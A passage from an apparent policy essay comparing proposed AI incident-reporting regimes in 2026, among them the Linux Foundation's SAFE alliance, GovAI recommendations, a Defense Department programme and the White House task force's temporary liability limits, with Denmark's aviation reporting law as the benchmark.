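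SAFE copies aviation's confidentiality but offers no legal immunity. The Linux Foundation, which published the draft, says SAFE would focus on learning instead of blame and respect existing legal obligations. A court or regulator could therefore still demand the records that members had preserved. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the idea had met very little resistance, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance.

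Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues in *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE also lacks a public body to fill NASA's role and would admit governments only as observers. Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and their lessons to be public by default. Denmark shows that a regulator can receive the reports itself if the law strictly limits how it uses them, but no such law applies to SAFE.

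GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) recommends legal protection more directly, proposing that governments test "safe harbor" arrangements for companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious incidents. This resembles the Danish system, which combines a duty to report with protection for those who do. In Congress, a draft defence bill from May would set up a reporting programme with protected disclosures, but only within the Defense Department and with few details so far, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

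The White House first responded to the visa-application incident with threats. After Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government, the Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its head, Jay Clayton, said the Force was considering compulsory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*).

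In mid-November the task force changed its approach and advised federal agencies to set explicit limits, for at least the next 12 months, on the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials worried that the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The chairman of the FTC, which was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, attended the meeting.

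This advice offers much weaker protection than the Danish law. Each agency decides how to apply it, so it might give companies too little assurance. It might also excuse too much, because Emergent mentions no exception for reckless or deliberate conduct. Nor does it bind the states, and California's lawsuit, which draws partly on OpenAI's own reports, followed within days of the meeting. Because of the time limit, a company that reports an incident in the eleventh month cannot be sure that an agency will still ignore the report in the thirteenth.
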